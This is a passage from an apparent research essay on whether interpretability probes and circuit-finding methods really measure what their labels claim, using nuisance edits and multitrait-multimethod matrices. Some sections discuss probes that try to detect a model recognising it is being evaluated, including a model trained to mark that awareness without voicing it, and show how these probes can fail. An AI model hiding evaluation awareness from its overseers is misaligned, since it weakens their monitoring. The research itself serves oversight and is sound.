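Leakage depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be 0.5 even if $a$ were 0.01. Conflict accuracy is unaffected by the nuisance until the nuisance outweighs the target. Both measures change more gradually in real activations, where noise blurs the scores, but only the edits directly measure the size of the dependence.

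At $\rho = 0.9$, nine of the 70 restaurant probes on Qwen had decodability statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within 0.01 AUROC. Their nuisance sensitivity ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. For the most sensitive of the nine, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score more than four-fifths of the way from one service class to the other. The corresponding range on Gemma was 0.25 to 0.63.

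On Qwen, equivalent probes also varied widely in their sensitivity to gender in biographies (0.09 to 0.42) and less in their sensitivity to the first person (0.11 to 0.22). All were fairly insensitive to negation (0.03 to 0.12). Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06.

The most accurate probe was not reliably the least sensitive to nuisance features. Among probes within 0.05 AUROC of the best, the rank correlation between decodability and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for restaurant reviews on Gemma to +0.38 for biographies on the same model. Most of the correlations were negative, so more accurate probes were often less sensitive. The +0.38 was the only positive correlation whose interval excluded zero, and Klein treats the intervals as descriptive because many of the probes are close variants. Still, someone choosing a probe by accuracy wouldn't know in advance whether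 the correlation was negative or positive.

Checking that a probe responds to the target also does little to show whether it tracks the target or something correlated with it. The most accurate restaurant probes all responded strongly to edits of the service opinion ($\mathrm{CF}_T$ between 0.84 and 1.19), but their sensitivity to the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of probes on patients' questions, reports a test of this kind. Changing only the grade that a probe should detect moved one probe's score 3.7 times more than paraphrasing did, and another's 6.2 times more. This is good convergent evidence, but a probe for $T + 0.6N$ would also pass the test.

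Klein gives several limits. Each experiment examines one nuisance, and the probes are all linear and mostly use activations averaged over a whole text. Two further language models judged that 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion or a fact, or had broken the text. The restaurant figures come from only 86 edits and depend somewhat on which edits the judges accept, though the ranking of the probes hardly changes. The study shows what in the text affects a score, but not what the model does with that information.

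### Where the dependence comes from

The probes became sensitive to nuisance features mainly because those features correlated with the target in the probes' training data. When Klein made each nuisance match the target in 90% of training texts, typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. If the nuisance's natural link with the target were the cause, negation should have had the larger effect, because in natural Amazon reviews it occurs in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both.

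A probe may learn to use features that are only correlated with the concept, even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training cases. If the correlated features also predict the correct class for the cases nearest the boundary, giving those features some weight moves the cases further away and widens the margin. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough, so ordinary probes have this problem too.

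The effect probably grows with the strength of the correlation. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and varied how strongly two of these were correlated. Probes identified the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it. Klein's probes were likewise much less sensitive at $\rho = 0.7$ than at $\rho = 0.9$. Klein's $\rho$ is a matching rate, so these values correspond to ordinary correlations of 0.4 and 0.8.

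Even uncorrelated training data don't always solve the problem, because the model's directions for the two concepts may overlap. Suppose an activation is $h = Tu + Nv + \text{noise}$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1 and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The simplest probe uses the difference between the average activations of the target classes, which is $u + kv$ with $k = 2\rho - 1$. Flipping the nuisance changes its score by $c + k$, and flipping the target changes it by $1 + kc$, so

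$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{c + k}{1 + kc}.$$

If the directions are at right angles ($c = 0$) and $\rho = 0.9$, the sensitivity is 0.8. Klein found about 0.75 in a simulation of this case. If the training data are uncorrelated ($k = 0$), the sensitivity equals the cosine. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the service and food directions was between 0.65 and 0.83. Klein predicted the simplest probe's sensitivity from this geometry with an average error of 0.11. Logistic regression can tilt its direction to compensate for the overlap, and the overlap affected it much less.

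### Remedies and their cost

Training on uncorrelated data removed most of the dependence. The most accurate probes then had sensitivities within 0.08 of zero for biographies and both Amazon settings, and between 0.02 and 0.28 for restaurant reviews on Qwen. Individual restaurant scores still typically moved by 0.25 in absolute terms, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits, but movements in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

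The best AUROC for restaurant reviews on Qwen was 0.924 with uncorrelated data and 0.966 at $\rho = 0.9$. This gap overstates how much training on uncorrelated data worsens a probe, because Klein tested each probe on data with the same correlation as its training data. When the food and service opinions usually match, a probe for one gains accuracy by using the other.

If a researcher has only correlated data but knows the nuisance labels, another option is to choose the probe with the highest conflict accuracy on development data. A researcher can also *erase* the nuisance before fitting the probe. Klein did this by measuring how the average activation differed between the two nuisance values within each target class, then projecting those differences out of every activation. These are the results on Qwen at $\rho = 0.9$, with the change in AUROC in brackets:

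| Setting | Sensitivity of the most accurate probe | Choosing by conflict accuracy | Choosing by conflict accuracy, with erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Biographies | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| Amazon, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.00 (0.000) |
| Amazon, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |

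Erasure reduced performance only slightly and worked better than choosing among ordinary probes, but the best restaurant probe's output still moved a third of the way between the service classes when only the food opinion changed. The remedies reduced performance more in an additional experiment on toxic comments that mention Muslims or LGBTQ people, where choosing by conflict accuracy with erased probes included lowered AUROC by about 0.035.

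Removing a nuisance that overlaps with the target also removes some of the target. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), projecting out a direction $v$ leaves a unit vector $u$ with a squared length of $1 - c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine between $u$ and $v$. At the cosines in the restaurant reviews, between 31% and 58% of the squared length would remain. A probe can still work with a shorter vector if the noise along it is small, which may be why accuracy fell so little.

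How the researcher estimates the nuisance direction also matters. Under the same simple model, the average difference between the nuisance groups across *all* texts is $v + ku$, so erasing it also removes much of the target whenever the two are correlated. He et al. examined this problem in models of medical images, where chest tubes are strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. Erasing the overall difference made the diagnosis harder to predict, yet the chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasing the differences within each diagnosis instead recovered most of the lost accuracy.

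Training a classifier for the nuisance and projecting out its direction carries a similar risk. Kumar and colleagues show that this classifier tends to use the target's features too, so the projection removes some of them, and repeated projections can destroy the target entirely. The same error can affect amnesic probing. If a model does worse after a researcher "removes" a concept, the cause may be the loss of a correlated one.

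### Control tasks and the dispute over probe complexity

Earlier critics of probing worried more about the probe's ability to learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on finds this information in the activations or learns to do the labelling itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels at random and trained the probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

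On ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but memorisation could account for more of the network's accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

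Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy of always using the most accurate probe. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can never be lower than $H(T \mid R)$. It therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between finding the information and learning the task.

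The argument is sound if the question is how much information is present, but that question is less interesting than it sounds. Pimentel and colleagues prove that a representation can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, and that BERT, an early transformer, loses none of that information under mild assumptions. A powerful enough probe could therefore find in BERT anything that someone could work out from the text. They conclude that researchers need a proper definition of how *easy* information is to extract.

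*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, so a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule scores worse. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrowed the dispute over how to control a probe by showing that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to randomising the representations.

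Researchers still use control tasks, with good reason. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a neural-network probe for object colour ranked the correct answer in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time in six models. It did at least as well with randomised labels. Without that control, the study would have wrongly reported that colour was decodable in every model.

The theoretical case for simple probes is also stronger than it was in 2019. Two models can behave identically even if their final activations differ by a linear transformation and a shift. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that the only families of simple probes unaffected by such differences are polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes are the simplest useful case, but quadratic probes have the same theoretical justification. On a task that required comparing two tokens, a quadratic probe's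 AUROC was 17 to 20 points higher than a linear probe's.

Success with a linear probe doesn't show that a network is organised around the concept. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) simulated networks that received a scrambled version of two hidden variables. A linear probe could recover both variables almost perfectly from a network with random weights and about 100 units. But the two variables explained only about 20% of the variation in a large random network's activations, compared with 99% in a trained one. Six pretrained vision models fell between these extremes.

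None of this work on complexity solves the problem of nuisance variables. A control task tests whether a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. A linear probe for $T + 0.6N$ may be quite bad at that, and so pass the test while still depending on $N$. Klein's probes were all linear, yet many depended heavily on the food.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

Prompt wording can also be a nuisance variable. Several groups have tried to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They subtract its average activation on prompts that look like ordinary use from its average on prompts that announce an evaluation, then measure how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, then paired them in all 36 combinations with the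 same task text.

Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.375 (about 68°). The choice of framings also determined whether larger models seemed more aware of evaluation. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies that disagreed about the sign both have results within this range.

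Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much of the rest arose because different framings ranked the models differently, so adding test items would hardly help. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison would need about nine pairs of framings, even on generous assumptions. The exact figures come from four models in one family. In two other families, the sign of the correlation also depended on the framing and differences between the models again accounted for little of the variance, but the sizes of the effects differed.

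A classifier that only counted words, without access to any model's activations, separated the two classes in the usual test set with an AUROC of 0.993. The evaluation examples were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so words like "choice" and "write" distinguished them. When Noël scrambled the labels used to define one study's directions, the resulting directions still achieved 70% to 116% of the published directions' scores.

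Noël doesn't claim that models fail to represent being tested, and these results don't show it. But a direction built from one pair of framings has an extreme version of the problem in Klein's study, because the wording matches the target in every training prompt. Varying the framings can break that correlation.

### Choosing nuisances for a severe test

A probe can easily pass a discriminant test if the researcher picks a nuisance variable that the probe is unlikely to confuse with the named concept. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test *severe* if it would very probably have exposed a flaw had there been one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) builds a statistical test on this principle, which an algorithm passes only if it predicts the intended outcome significantly better than one it should not predict. That requirement is fairly weak for a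 probe, because a probe that predicts service better than food can still change its output a lot when only the food changes.

The best candidates for nuisances are attributes that predict the target label in the probe's training data, because most of the dependence in Klein's study came from the training data. An easy way to find some of them is to run a word-counting classifier like Noël's on the training texts. For a deception probe, these attributes might include role-play or particular topics. Researchers should also test concepts close in meaning to the target, because their directions may overlap even when the training data are balanced.

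The test also needs to be able to detect a bad probe. A researcher can check this by training a probe on data in which the nuisance matches the target 90% of the time. If the edits don't expose that probe, they are too few or too weak for another probe's success to mean much. Placebo edits should change about as much text as the nuisance edits. Klein's placebo edits were smaller than the human rewrites of the restaurant reviews, so some of the movement there may reflect the amount of rewriting.

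Even a severe test checks only the nuisance variable it was designed for. Suppose a probe's score is $T + aN_1 + bN_2$, where $N_1$ is the opinion of the food and $N_2$ is whether the review is long. Edits that change only the food opinion reveal $a$. If $a$ is 0, these edits leave the score unchanged, whatever the value of $b$. In one of Coston's examples, a university admissions algorithm passed the test for gender, but the same test could not establish that the algorithm predicted the intended outcome better than it predicted race.

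## Crossing capabilities with methods in one matrix

Suppose a researcher scores every head in a model for arithmetic with two methods, and the two sets of scores correlate 0.35. If arithmetic and grammar scores correlate 0.60 within each method, most of what each method measures has little to do with arithmetic, even though the 0.35 correlation looks like convergent evidence for the label "arithmetic head". A researcher can notice this only by measuring at least two capabilities with at least two methods and comparing all the results. Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced a table for this purpose in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A *trait* is a lasting property of a person, such as intelligence. In a study of a network, the capability named in the label replaces the trait.

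### Four kinds of entry

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A person's score on an anxiety questionnaire depends on how anxious they are and on how they fill in questionnaires, since some people tick "agree" to almost anything. The variation in scores that comes from the method is called *method variance*. It can make two questionnaires correlate even if they measure unrelated traits.

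The multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix lists the correlation between every pair of measures. There are four kinds of entry:

| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Same trait** | Reliability: does the measure agree with itself? | Convergence: do two methods agree about the trait? |
| **Different traits** | Overlap from related traits, a shared method, or both | Overlap without a shared trait or method, which serves as a baseline |

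Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading the matrix:

1. Different methods agree about the same trait, well enough to be worth pursuing.
2. This agreement is higher than the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. It is also higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits are related in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. If courtesy is closer to honesty than to poise in one part of the matrix, it should be so in the others.

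Only the first criterion concerns convergent evidence. The other three are tests of discriminant evidence.

### An invented matrix in which one criterion fails

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher scores 1,000 heads for arithmetic and for grammar. The ablation score is how much accuracy drops when the head is turned off. The probe score is how well a probe on the head's output predicts a relevant property, such as the size of a sum or whether a verb is plural. The values in brackets are reliabilities.

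| | Arithmetic, ablation | Grammar, ablation | Arithmetic, probe | Grammar, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, ablation | (0.85) | | | |
| Grammar, ablation | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Arithmetic, probe | **0.35** | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Grammar, probe | 0.15 | **0.35** | 0.60 | (0.85) |

The two arithmetic scores correlate at 0.35, far more than chance would produce across 1,000 heads and more than the 0.15 between scores that share neither capability nor method. But arithmetic and grammar scores from the same method correlate at 0.60, so the matrix fails the third criterion. The fourth can't be tested here because two capabilities have only one relationship between them, which leaves no pattern to compare across methods.

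A head's ablation score for arithmetic therefore predicts its ablation score for grammar better than it predicts its probe score for arithmetic. This could happen if some heads write large vectors to the residual stream, because removing such a head would harm most tasks, whatever the head does.

Most of the 0.60 probably comes from the methods, not from the model using many of the same heads for arithmetic and grammar. If shared heads explained it, an arithmetic score from ablation should also agree fairly well with a grammar score from a probe, but that correlation is only 0.15. The matrix still contains some evidence about arithmetic, because 0.35 is well above 0.15. Readers could not tell how limited that evidence is from a paper that reported only the 0.35.

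It's easy to confuse the second criterion with the third. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity*, a web page of standards for circuit claims, adapts the matrix to circuits. Its formula states the second criterion: two methods must agree more when they measure the same circuit than when they measure different circuits. But its verbal explanation states the third, comparing this agreement with that between "different circuits measured by the same method". The invented matrix satisfies the formula but not the explanation.

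### How strong method variance can be

Most of the real matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected failed the third criterion. In a 1937 study of rats, the experimenter measured hunger and thirst both by an obstruction the rats had to cross and by how much they ran in an activity wheel. Hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 in the wheel, about as highly as each wheel measure correlated with itself when repeated (0.83 and 0.92). The two measures of hunger correlated only 0.48 and the two measures of thirst only 0.33, so the wheel seems to have measured mainly how much a rat runs.

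Another study measured people's attitudes towards their fathers and their bosses, using interviews and a checklist of descriptive traits. In the interviews, the two attitudes correlated 0.64, which alone might have seemed to confirm a general attitude towards authority. But when one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08. The interview and checklist measures of attitude towards the boss didn't agree either (−0.10). A researcher who uses only one search method and finds that two capabilities depend on similar heads is in the same position as someone who has only the interviews.

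Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on the purpose of the measurement. A tendency to agree with any statement contaminates a measure of anxiety, but it is the trait being measured in a study of acquiescence. For a language model, answering in multiple-choice format is a method if the label is "hazardous knowledge" and a capability if the label is "multiple-choice answering". Test formats can therefore serve as methods in the matrix, just as search methods can. Crossing biology and chemistry with multiple-choice and open questions would have shown what the head from the WMDP experiment did.

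Campbell and Fiske think that two clearly different methods are enough to show convergence, but that testing for discrimination has no natural end, because a measure that differs from measures of traits B and C may still be indistinguishable from a measure of trait D. A test of social poise, they remark, is probably easy to distinguish from a test of aesthetic interests, but it should also be distinguishable from a test of leadership. They recommend including at least two traits that should be independent in theory, because a correlation between those traits is easier to attribute to the method.

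### What takes the place of the people tested

Each correlation in a psychologist's matrix is calculated across people. In a network, the equivalent of a person depends on what the researcher compares.

When researchers compare importance scores, the components take the place of people. Each head has one score for every combination of capability and method, and the correlations are computed across heads. When methods return sets of components instead of scores, the Jaccard index between two sets, compared with its chance level, can replace the correlation.

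The choice of components affects every entry in the matrix. An MLP block is a much larger part of a model than an attention head, and removing a block usually does more harm. If a researcher scores blocks and heads together, the scores for any two tasks will correlate highly just because the blocks score high on both. Calculating the correlations separately for heads and blocks avoids this.

When researchers compare probes, prompts take the place of the people in a psychology study. Every probe scores each prompt, and the correlations are calculated across prompts, so they depend on which prompts are chosen. If most of the deceptive prompts also involve role-play, a deception probe and a role-play probe will correlate even if both are perfect. If nearly all the prompts are honest, two good deception probes may hardly correlate, because most of the variation in their scores is noise. Campbell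 and Fiske warn that the matrix is especially hard to interpret when the sample restricts the range of some traits more than others.

### A partial matrix for circuits

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks with two methods. This design supplies much of an MTMM matrix, although they don't present it as an MTMM study. The tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic (such as "true and (false or true)"), indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. The models are Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B.

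Both methods are variants of attribution patching. *EAP-IG* averages the gradient over several steps between the original and the altered input. *RelP* replaces the gradient with a signal from a modified backward pass, which redistributes the credit for the output from layer to layer. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these circuits.

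They did all this at two scales. At the component level, the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, between 234 and 1,188 per model. At the neuron level, they are individual MLP neurons, of which each model has between about 229,000 and 350,000. These are the average Jaccard indices between task circuits:

| Comparison | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, same method | Not reported | Not reported |
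| Same task, different methods | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 | Near zero |
| Different tasks, both RelP | About 0.38 | Near zero |
| Different tasks, different methods | Not reported | Not reported |

At the component level, the third criterion fails under both methods. An addition circuit from EAP-IG resembles the EAP-IG circuit for another task more than it resembles RelP's circuit for addition. The two methods use the same altered inputs and output measure, so they should agree closely, which makes the result worse than it appears from the numbers. Campbell and Fiske regard reliability and validity as two ends of a scale, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. EAP-IG and RelP are fairly close to the reliability end.

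The methods disagree mainly because they select different kinds of components, not because their circuits differ in size. The sizes that Li and Subramani list for the addition circuits would have allowed an index as high as about 0.67 to 0.91, depending on the model. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG chose 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and no heads, whereas about 39% of RelP's circuit was heads. With so few blocks to choose from, EAP-IG's circuits could hardly differ between tasks. In the Gemma models, its circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical, so either label would have fitted the same components.

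At the neuron level, the order reverses. The circuits for most pairs of tasks share almost nothing, while the two methods' circuits for the same task have an index of 0.16. That is low, but random sets of a few thousand neurons would overlap far less. Among the task pairs, the exception is the two ARC tasks, whose circuits have an index of 0.35 to 0.56 within one method. This overlap is reasonable because both sets of questions come from the same benchmark, but it makes "hard science question neurons" a poor label. The two methods' circuits overlap most for addition, with an index of 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the model.

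The results partly support the fourth criterion. At the component level, the circuits for the two ARC tasks overlap most under both methods. Under RelP, they also overlap heavily with the circuit for the colour question (0.46 to 0.86), which shares their multiple-choice format. The circuits therefore contain some information about the tasks, though the choice of method has a larger effect on which components they include.

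### The missing entries

The published results aren't enough to fill in the same-task, same-method row, which requires extracting each circuit twice from separate examples. The nearest substitute is Li and Subramani's *reuse*, the average share of a single example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Median reuse for components was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP, and for neurons it was 3.9% and 4.5%. But reuse compares one example with a summary of a thousand, so a task circuit could be very stable across two large samples even if reuse is low.

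The more important missing entry is the overlap between circuits that differ in both task and method, such as EAP-IG's addition circuit and RelP's Boolean circuit. If that index were 0.20, the 0.23 for the same task would be almost no evidence that the overlap depends on the task. If it were 0.05, roughly what two random sets of a tenth of the components would give, then 0.23 would show modest but real convergence. The circuits already exist, so computing this entry would require no new experiments.

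### What removing the circuits adds

Li and Subramani also removed each circuit by setting its outputs to zero, then tested the model on 200 new examples of every task. *Necessity* is how much more accuracy the model loses from this than from removing a random set of the same size and type, divided by its original accuracy. The *specificity gap* is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

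| Units and method | Necessity | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Removing a task's component circuit hurts that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit. Even RelP's 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points, and it is close to zero in the other three models. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced outputs with their averages instead of zeros.

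The necessity of EAP-IG's component circuits is probably overstated. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for a random control set. A control made of heads instead would do less damage, even if the circuit had nothing to do with addition. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use random sets.

Addition is an exception at the component level. Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits, this time using only components that appear in every example's circuit, and separately removed the components exclusive to each task. For most tasks, removing these components damaged performance on other tasks at least as much as on their own. Removing those exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This is the study's best component-level evidence of specificity. But none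 of the other five tasks involves numbers, so the components might serve number handling in general. The method also differs slightly between tasks, because the altered inputs for addition are entirely different sums, while those for Boolean logic change only one element of the expression.

Neuron circuits have a different weakness, which is that they leave out most of what the model uses on any one example. A task's circuit covers only about 4% of the neurons that matter for a typical example. The neurons that examples share may also be the wrong ones. For indirect object identification, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found that removing 256 shared sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B also left accuracy unchanged, but removing the most important features for each individual sentence made the correct name far less probable. They conclude that the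 shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence. The label "name-selection features" would therefore be wrong for the shared features, since it describes the ones that the search left out.

### Shared machinery or shared method

Li and Subramani reply to their own criticism by suggesting that circuits for different tasks may overlap because the model uses the same parts for many purposes, which might help it generalise. In that case the overlap is a fact about the model, and nobody should expect every capability to have its own components.

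Some of the evidence supports this. For every task except addition, removing the components that two circuits shared did more damage than removing the rest of either circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads) belong to all six EAP-IG circuits. At the last position of the prompt, one of these heads directs 34% of its attention to the digits in an addition problem, 47% to the names in an indirect-object sentence and 47% to the truth values in a Boolean expression. A researcher who studied only addition might have called it a digit head, but it seems to attend to whichever tokens the current task is about.

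But reuse alone can't explain why the two methods disagree. If the model relies on a common core and both methods detect it, their circuits for the same task should overlap by at least as much as the core, and an index of 0.23 is too low for that. Either EAP-IG exaggerates the core or RelP misses it. RelP's low necessity gives some support to the second possibility, since ablating its component circuits does little more damage than ablating random ones.

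Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two methods fail to agree about a trait: neither method measures it, one measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. For most of these tasks, a mixture of the first two seems likely at the component level, because EAP-IG finds components that matter for everything and RelP finds many that hardly matter. The third explanation would mean that no fixed set of components serves the task across examples, which fits the neuron results better, especially for indirect object identification.

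### Grids of probes

Probes also have method variance. Several groups have asked whether multilingual models work internally in English, whatever language they read and write. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares two kinds of probe for the language of a model's intermediate states. One uses clusters in the activations, and the other translates the activations into words from the model's vocabulary. The clustering probe identifies the language earlier in the network and finds a weaker bias towards English. These differences are systematic, so the claim that "the model thinks in English" partly reflects the vocabulary-based method.

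A full matrix would also need several constructs. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a suitable set of probes. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised that someone was evaluating it, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The sign served as a label for testing other ways of detecting such awareness.

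Six of their ten linear probes form a grid. The probes differ in the construct that defines the positive cases, which come from the original model's written reasoning:

- *Evaluation intent*: the model infers that the user's purpose is to test it.
- *Test question*: the model infers that the question looks like part of a test.
- *Either* of the two.

For each construct, Donnelly and colleagues fitted one probe from the difference between average activations and another by training a classifier. They then measured how well each probe's scores, on the specially trained model, predicted the section sign. These are the median AUROCs across four benchmarks, just before the model starts to reason:

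| Construct | Difference of averages | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation intent | 0.519 | 0.542 |
| Test question | 0.642 | 0.477 |
| Either | 0.661 | 0.635 |

No probe did well. Even the best score, 0.661, was below the 95th percentile of a set of neutral directions (0.692). The fitting method mattered as much as the construct. For test questions, changing the method lowered the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.477.

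However, this table compares each probe only with the section sign, not with the other probes, so it is not an MTMM matrix. Donnelly and colleagues don't report correlations between the probes' scores, and the AUROCs don't determine them. Two probes with an AUROC of 0.65 may detect the same cases or different ones. Two probes at 0.5 may agree perfectly while both track something unrelated to evaluation. Filling in the matrix would require scoring the same prompts with all six probes and correlating the results.

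The "either" construct would have to be left out. Of its 1,168 positive sentences, 1,047 are test-question cases, so a high correlation between its probe and the test-question probe would not be evidence of method variance. The remaining two constructs differ in subject matter as well as meaning. About three-quarters of the evaluation-intent sentences come from two collections of harmful requests, which supply only 1% of the test-question sentences. A low correlation between these probes might therefore mean only that one responds to harmful requests and the other to exam questions. A better design would include harmful exam questions and harmless requests that reveal the user's intention to test the model.

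The section sign isn't an equally good criterion for both constructs either. Across prompts, it had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test questions and −0.09 with the model's remarks about intent. A probe that measures intent well could therefore score poorly in this comparison.

The same kind of grid is possible for steering. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) studies five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, and considers two ways of extracting a direction from the same 50 pairs of prompts. Extracting every trait both ways would give ten directions and 45 comparisons: 5 between methods for the same trait, 20 between traits within a method, and 20 where both trait and method differ. Different directions can have the same effect on a model's output, so comparing their effects on outputs for a common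 set of prompts would be safer than comparing the angles between them.

### Estimating the share of each source

The criteria say which correlation should be larger, but not how much of a score comes from the capability. Psychologists estimate this with *factor models*, which treat each score as a weighted sum of an unobserved trait, an unobserved method effect and an error. In the simplest version, every score has the same share of variance from its capability, $a$, and the same share from its method, $b$. Let $p$ be the correlation between the two capabilities and $q$ the correlation between the two methods' effects. Then

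$$\begin{aligned}
r_{\text{same capability, different method}} &= a + bq,\\
r_{\text{different capability, same method}} &= ap + b,\\
r_{\text{both different}} &= ap + bq.
\end{aligned}$$

In the invented matrix these are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.15. With three equations and four unknowns, the data don't determine $a$, $b$, $p$ and $q$. If the capabilities are unrelated ($p = 0$), then $a = 0.20$, $b = 0.60$ and $q = 0.25$. If the methods are unrelated ($q = 0$), then $a = 0.35$, $b = 0.45$ and $p \approx 0.43$. Both solutions reproduce the matrix exactly, but the share due to the capability is 20% in the first and 35% in the second. The data do determine the share unique to one capability, $a(1-p) = 0.20$, and the share unique to one method, $b(1-q) = 0.45$, but not how to divide the remaining 0.15 between capabilities and methods.

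Campbell and Fiske discuss a real case of this problem, in which students answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. One analysis attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, just over 21% to the form of the questions and just over 11% to their content. The general factor might be practical knowledge from time spent in workshops, which the test is meant to measure, or skill at the multiple-choice format that all the questions shared. Only more distinct methods and traits could distinguish these explanations. Heads that matter for every task in a language model are ambiguous in the same way, since they might support a general capability or handle a format that the tasks share.

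Letting the shares differ between measures adds unknowns. With two capabilities and two methods, there are ten unknowns and only six correlations. With three of each, there are 24 unknowns and 36 correlations, but if the shares are roughly equal, the extra correlations mostly repeat the same three equations and the solution is almost as uncertain as before.

*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full model, which lets traits correlate with each other and methods correlate with each other, often fails to reach a solution or returns impossible values such as negative variances. This happens even with data simulated to fit the model. Many researchers therefore use a restricted version, such as one that assumes the methods are unrelated. In the invented example, that assumption alone would raise the capability's share from 20% to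 35%. Experts don't agree on which restrictions are best.

Marsh and colleagues suggest returning to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, but with correlations corrected for random error. They make this correction by measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, and then test statistically whether the same-trait correlations are higher than the others. For attention heads, the indicators could be importance scores from separate batches of prompts. The statistical tests would need some adjustment. Their worked example has 18,047 respondents, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and most of them may matter very little for a given task. A correlation across all the heads could then depend on a handful with large scores, so a researcher should check whether it holds without them.

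## Testing the claim that certain heads and neurons do arithmetic

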